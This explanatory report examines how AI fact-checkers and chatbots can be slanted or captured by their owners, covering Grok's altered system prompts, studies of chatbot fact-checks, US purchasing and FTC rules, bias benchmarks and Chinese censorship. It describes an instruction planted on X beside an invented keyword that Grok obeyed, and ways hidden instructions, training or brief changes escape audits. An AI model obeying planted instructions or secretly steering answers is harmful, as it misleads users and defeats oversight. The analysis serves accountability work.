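This is largely because ChatGPT 3.5 was poor at checking true news. It identified 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13. The human checks had helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely did. DeVerna and colleagues also showed everyone the same prewritten replies from a general chatbot, whereas the bots used by He and colleagues could search the web, had instructions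 for fact-checking and answered questions in a live conversation.

The two teams agree that wrong verdicts are dangerous. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by about 13 points. Their results differ on inconclusive verdicts. ChatGPT's uncertainty raised belief in false headlines by 9 points, while a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both of the later experiments. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information, which a hopeful reader can take as mild support. "Unverifiable" sounds more like a reason for doubt when it comes from a bot that has just searched the web. An operator could exploit this by making a bot call an inconvenient story unverifiable, which might damage the story's credibility without stating anything clearly false. However, the verdict's effect on trust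 in true headlines was inconsistent, with a fall in one experiment and a slight rise in the other.

The design of the later study, by He and colleagues, may also make its results look too good. It compared each person's ratings before and after using a bot, so some people may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. DeVerna and colleagues instead compared randomly assigned groups, including one that saw no fact-checks. The later study also required everyone to talk to the bot. When DeVerna and colleagues let people choose whether to see ChatGPT's checks, those who opened them were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones ChatGPT had correctly flagged. They may have opened the checks for headlines they already found believable.

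### What published prompts and outside tests would miss

After the South Africa episode, xAI promised to publish its prompts. The five main episodes show how far that can help:

| Episode | How the answers changed | How people found out | Would an accurate public prompt have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, sources critical of Musk and Trump | System prompt limited the search | Users asked Grok for its instructions | Yes |
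| May 2025, South Africa | System prompt | Grok raised the subject in unrelated replies | Yes |
| July 2025, antisemitic posts | Code change restored old instructions | Users saw the posts | Only if it included the restored lines, which xAI's did not |
| July 2025, searches for Musk's views | Training, acting through search | Users read the search log | No |
| October 2026, voting advice | Search terms and sources, possibly hidden instructions | Researchers repeated a question across 479 races | Unknown |

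xAI's public collection covers the Grok chat assistant and the bot on X. In July 2025, staff updated it by hand, and Willison recommended a system that would publish each new prompt automatically when it came into use. That would prevent accidental gaps, but a company that wanted to deceive people could still add instructions elsewhere in its software. An outside auditor would need access to the running system to confirm that the public copy is complete. Even a complete prompt wouldn't reveal changes to training or to the ranking of search results. It would also miss instructions that outsiders hide in material the model retrieves. In February 2025 someone posted such an instruction on X next to an invented keyword, and Grok obeyed it when users asked about that word.

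Change logs also record the date of each change and the previous wording, so the Times could rerun old prompts and measure their effect. Requiring a second employee to approve each change would stop one employee acting alone from repeating the February or May episodes. But it offers little protection against the owner, whose staff would presumably approve the changes the owner wants. People could read the instructions about media bias and political incorrectness while they were in force because the prompt was published.

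Search logs have been one of the best safeguards, because ordinary users could read them and discover that Grok was looking up Musk's posts. They are less useful when a company has removed sources before the search begins, because they can't list pages the system couldn't find.

Outside tests can detect slant from any cause, including training, because they depend only on the checker's answers. Short episodes are hard to catch this way. A weekly test run at a random time has only a 10% chance of falling within a 16-hour change like the one in July 2025, and a daily test has a 67% chance. Narrow slant is also hard to detect. If a checker is slanted to give false answers to 1% of questions, a random sample of 100 questions has a 37% chance of including none of them, and if it includes one or two, they would look like ordinary errors. Testers therefore need flip tests that involve the owner's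 interests, like the comparison of Musk and Gates, run on the consumer product as well as the developer interface.

Disclosure may not drive users away from a slanted fact-checker. In He and colleagues' second experiment, where people saw examples of each bot's sources before choosing, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

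## Government rules on truthful and neutral AI

Outsiders can show that a chatbot is slanted, but they usually can't make the company hand over its system prompts, search filters or training records. A government can, but it also has its own opinions about what chatbots should say. The United States has approached the problem through government contracts and consumer protection law, while China directly regulates what chatbots may say.

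### What the US government asks of the models it buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for LLMs that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

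The order's first principle is close to a definition of truth-telling AI, but its second starts from one side's complaints. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) that the order lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, but none associated with the right.

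In December 2025, the White House budget office turned the principles into purchasing rules with memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo requires agencies to write both principles into every new contract for an LLM, and into existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memo isn't binding for national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

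It has two levels of disclosure:

| Every vendor must supply | An agency may also ask for |
|---|---|
| An acceptable use policy | System prompts, especially for disputed or uncertain subjects |
| Summary documents on the model, system or data | Steps in training that affect factual accuracy |
| Tutorials or guides for users | The kinds of output that filters block |
| A way to report answers that break the principles | Results and methods of tests for bias |
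| | Changes made to comply with the rules of any other government |

The minimum level would do little to reveal capture. A vendor could supply all four items while its system prompt told the model to ignore sources critical of the company's owner, as Grok's did in February 2025. An agency that asked for the system prompt would be much more likely to notice, but the memo lets each agency decide whether to ask and doesn't require the vendor's disclosures to be made public. The last item on the longer list lets an agency ask what a developer changed to satisfy Colorado or China, but the list has no matching item for changes made to please the federal government.

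The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on 8 May, puts the memo into practice with a contract clause that also binds subcontractors. The vendor must test for political slant on sets of questions that the government approves, using pairs of matching prompts where feasible. It must repeat its checks every year and warn the department before any change likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. If the department finds a serious breach and the vendor doesn't fix it in time, it can withhold payment, switch off functions or end the contract.

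The letter excludes products such as Word and Excel, in which AI is a minor element. For now it also excludes the department's management and operating contracts, because officials haven't worked out how to apply the policy to research.

The executive order forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements. The Department of Energy's clause goes further, ruling out any systematic slant for or against a party or viewpoint in the system's default answers, whatever the cause. Suppose an agency uses a chatbot to check claims, and one party's politicians make more false claims that year. An accurate chatbot would systematically disfavour that party. The vendor could defend it under the clause's truth-seeking requirement, but the department would decide whether that requirement or the neutrality requirement took priority.

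### The theory that undisclosed steering is deception

Purchasing rules don't protect someone who asks a public chatbot about a politician. A second order, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, goes beyond government purchasing. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when that law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

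The deadline passed in March 2026 without a statement, and in May Colorado replaced the law that the order had singled out. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), some observers assumed the agency had dropped the idea. But on 1 July the FTC (2026) announced a proposed statement on the "suppression of accuracy". The commissioners had approved it by two votes to none, and the agency invited comments until the end of the month.

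The theory rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains how the FTC applies this to chatbots. AI companies have told the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give users what they asked for as accurately as the technology allows, so consumers expect this. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal therefore deceives them. The FTC's example is a developer who trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

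A company's reasons for steering its AI's output make no difference. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy and Output* (2026), the FTC's examples include steering to advance an ideology, to placate public or political pressure, and to avoid liability under a state law.

If a chatbot makes an ordinary error because the technology is imperfect, such as inventing a crime figure, the FTC does not consider it deception. A company that misstated how often this happens could still be liable. The exemption makes sense, since otherwise every wrong answer would be an offence, but it leaves unclear how to treat behaviour that is neither a simple factual error nor deliberate steering. Grok 4's habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering may be an example, since it seems to have come from training without anyone having asked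 for it.

A company can also avoid liability by telling users what its system is designed to do, prominently enough to change what they expect. A line in the terms of service is not enough. A chatbot that openly describes itself as conservative or progressive would therefore be legal. Arnold & Porter note that the details are unclear, such as whether a company could avoid liability by saying that its answers comply with anti-discrimination law.

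The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal in late August 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) described it as a proposal on 19 August, and its Federal Register entry showed no final version at the end of the month. Even a final version would not be a law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls a policy statement the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. To punish a company, the FTC would still have to prove a breach of Section 5.

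### What the proposal gets right

Users usually can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from capture or an honest mistake, but the FTC could, because it can make a company hand over documents. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial* (2026) argues that the integrity of AI answers has become a consumer protection issue now that people rely on them for financial, legal and medical decisions.

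Some critics of the proposal accept parts of it. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that AI companies are not exempt from Section 5, that motive is no defence, that small print doesn't cure a misleading impression, and that the law should treat deliberate steering differently from technical failure. The FTC has already acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, including one that sold a "robot lawyer".

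Grok's search filter of February 2025 would make a strong case under this theory. xAI marketed Grok as truth-seeking, the filter removed sources because of what they said about two named people, and nobody told users. An investigator could establish all of this from documents, without deciding whether Musk spreads misinformation.

### Who decides what is accurate

Most cases would be harder. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, three groups that campaign for free expression online, want the FTC to withdraw the statement, mainly because it would make a government agency the judge of which answers are accurate enough. They compare it to a rule for newspapers, which also say they try to report the truth and which readers also rely on. Few people would call it consumer protection if an agency could order any newspaper with an undisclosed ideology to change its editing or print a prominent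 warning.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also argue that no unslanted model exists for developers to return to. A model is of little use for answering questions before post-training, in which somebody has to choose which answers to reward. Courts have held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers a social network's choices about which posts to show, and the groups argue that it also covers developers' choices about which answers to reward.

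Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is only policing misleading sales claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. This reply is convincing for specific claims but much weaker for slogans. If a company says its chatbot searches the whole web but has blocked a list of newspapers, the FTC can prove the claim false. But Sayyed points out that the FTC has also read phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" as promising undistorted accuracy, although the law normally treats such phrases as harmless exaggeration. He would limit the FTC's theory to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated rule, used the sources it named, or avoided data it was supposed to avoid.

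The FTC's evidence is also thin. To show what consumers expect, it relies on a report that more than 90% of the time they accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed says this shows that consumers trust AI, but not what they believe about how companies train their models. The FTC's evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news article about an employee's remarks. He suggests that the FTC first use its powers to collect evidence on what companies promise, what users expect, and whether companies do train models this way.

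Requiring disclosure also raises a free speech problem. US law lets the government make companies state plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. The three groups argue that announcing that a company has put ideology before accuracy goes beyond plain fact, because it is a confession in terms chosen by the government. They would prefer a rule requiring companies to publish their system prompts. The prompts already exist, so companies would not have to describe their own values, and 89% of participants in a 2026 study the groups cite supported some degree of openness about the prompts. The rule would be useful but limited, since Grok's published prompts left out some important instructions and could not have shown the effects of training.

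### Can the FTC override state law?

The FTC says that Section 5 overrides state law where the two conflict, and gives Colorado's AI law as its main example. According to the FTC, a developer that might be liable when customers use its model to discriminate could be tempted to alter the model's answers, and doing so without telling users would deceive them.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replies that only Congress can override state laws in this way, and that Congress has considered doing so and declined. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) also argue that obeying the law can't be deceptive, because reasonable consumers expect companies to obey it. This argument goes a little too far, since people may expect a company to follow the law without knowing that a particular law has changed the answers they get.

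Sayyed has a stronger argument, based on the FTC's own disclosure route. If a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them what its system is designed to do, it can follow Colorado's law, tell users so, and comply with both state and federal law, so there is no conflict for federal law to resolve. The International Center for Law & Economics also knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both. The FTC could still argue that state laws interfere with its work by making secret steering more likely, but a court would probably want to see an example.

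The three groups also cite a precedent. The Federal Communications Commission published a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and later tried to enforce its principles against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010 because a policy statement gives an agency no new powers.

Colorado's revised law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers automated systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It excludes systems not intended for such uses, so it has little to do with fact-checking chatbots. EPIC adds that a biased system that influences such decisions may itself break Section 5, since the FTC has treated discriminatory technology as an unfair practice before.

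### A rule against capture as a means of capture

A rule against secretly steering AI models could expose companies that do it, but could also help the government steer the models itself. To investigate this, the FTC needs the power to question companies about their models, and the companies know that it can use this power selectively.

The proposal gives the campaign groups reason to worry. Its examples of steering concern "equity", historical injustice and left-wing ideology. It exempts refusals made for cybersecurity, and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment doesn't protect, although these also frustrate a user without warning. Sayyed, who is far more sympathetic to the FTC than the groups, calls this selective and says the same test should apply to every undisclosed goal. The groups add that, up to July 2026, neither the FTC nor the rest of the administration had acted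 against xAI over Grok. Shortly after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI won a defence contract worth $200 million. By contrast, the president had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products. Other disputes contributed to that order, including one over military use of Anthropic's models, so it doesn't clearly show how the FTC would behave.

The three groups also note that the White House has accused a former official of falsely denying that the 2020 election was stolen, though it was not stolen. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, which contradicts the conclusion of a World Health Organization committee that reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses. A chatbot that contradicted either position would be accurate, but the government might call it ideological.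 The groups would object just as much if a future administration used the same power to police models' output on climate science.

The FTC could change what chatbots say without even bringing a case. Suppose a company thinks that a blunt, accurate answer on one disputed subject is worth $1 million a year to it, and that an investigation would cost $50 million in legal fees and lost business. It would expect to save money by softening the answer if the blunt one raised the yearly chance of an investigation by more than two percentage points. Vague rules make this worse, because the company can't tell which answers are safe. If it softened the answer without telling users, it would be secretly steering what they read to please a third party. That is deception under the FTC's theory, but the FTC would have little reason to pursue it.

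The risk is smaller if the rule covers only what a company did and what it told its users. An official deciding whether a company filtered out a newspaper has less room for political bias than one deciding whether an answer was the best possible. Requiring companies to disclose changes requested by any government, including their own, would also help. The JAWBONE Act, a bill that senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced in June 2026, would let AI companies sue federal officials who coerce them into adding, changing or removing what their systems say. An agency could still choose to investigate only its opponents, but these measures would limit what it could demand of them.

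### How developers measure slant

The Department of Energy's clause relies on vendors to test their own models, and the large developers already do. For *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair making the same request from opposite sides. One prompt might ask for an argument that the Democrats' approach to health care is better, and the other for an argument that the Republicans' is. An AI grader read both answers and judged whether they were equally thorough, engaged and well argued. It also recorded whether each answer acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused the request.

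| Model (2025) | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The gaps between the top four are too small to mean much, particularly as Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the grader. The models differed more in how often they mentioned the other side's case, which Claude Opus 4.1 did in 46% of answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%.

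In *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from neutral to emotionally charged on either side. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. They stayed close to neutral on calm questions but showed more bias on charged ones, especially strongly worded left-wing prompts.

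OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers every kind of answer, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, the rate among political answers could be as high as 1%.

Readers see more political slant in AI answers than the developers' graders do. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), showed about 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Readers thought nearly all the models leaned left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, and Republicans became more interested in using them.

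The three tests measure different things, so a model can pass one and fail another. A model that writes equally good essays for both parties may still favour one when it has to choose, as later versions of Grok and GPT did when researchers asked them for voting advice in October 2026.

None of the three measures accuracy. For example, one prompt might ask a chatbot to explain how the new mayor's policies reduced crime, and another how they increased it. If crime has doubled, the model can still get a top score for even-handedness by writing two equally polished essays, even though one explains a fall in crime that never happened. Readers' impressions have the same weakness, because a correct answer can look slanted to readers who have the facts wrong.

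Requiring a checker to flag equal numbers of claims from each party can force it to make mistakes. Suppose it reviews 100 claims from each of two parties, and 30 of the first party's claims are false but only 20 of the second's. A perfect checker would flag 30 and 20. To flag 25 from each, it would have to clear five false claims by the first party and reject five true ones by the second. A fairer test would compare error rates. A checker that gets 10% of true claims and 10% of false claims wrong, whoever makes them, would flag 34 of the first party's claims and 26 of the second's, and neither party would have grounds to complain of bias.

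A tester can calculate error rates only after somebody has decided which claims are true, which again raises the problem of who judges. Paired prompts avoid that problem, which is probably one reason developers and governments like them. Rozado and Tetlock (2026), whom Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite, propose testing a model's political preferences separately from its "epistemic integrity". They also warn that even a model trained on the ratings of a perfectly representative group would absorb the assumptions of that group's society and time.

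### China's rules and what they do to answers

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, also require both accuracy and political conformity. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must take steps to make the answers more accurate and reliable. They must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that, for example, incites people to subvert state power or damages national unity.

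A technical standard from 2024 turns this into a test with pass marks. The company writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and for these the refusal rate may not exceed 5%. The company therefore can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether, and the model's answers must still satisfy the content rules.

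In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. The department has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but academic researchers have found a similar pattern. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) repeatedly put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's 32%, compared with less than 3% for OpenAI's and Meta's.

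The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers when they did reply. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. An answer like that could mislead anybody who hadn't heard of Liu, whereas users can at least see from a refusal that something is missing. The Chinese models censored more than American ones in English too, although plenty of uncensored English text about China exists. This suggests that developers' deliberate choices matter more than gaps in the training text.

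The American rules are much weaker than China's. The purchasing rules bind only companies that sell to the government, the FTC's statement would not be law, and a company can challenge either in court. China's rules cover every chatbot offered to the public there. They show that a legal duty to be accurate does little to protect users when the authority that imposes it also decides which facts a model may state.

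Chinese censorship also reaches users outside China, because anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models and build products on them. A US agency that buys such a product can use M-26-04 to ask what the developer changed to satisfy a foreign government, but someone who uses the same product at home has no right to an answer.
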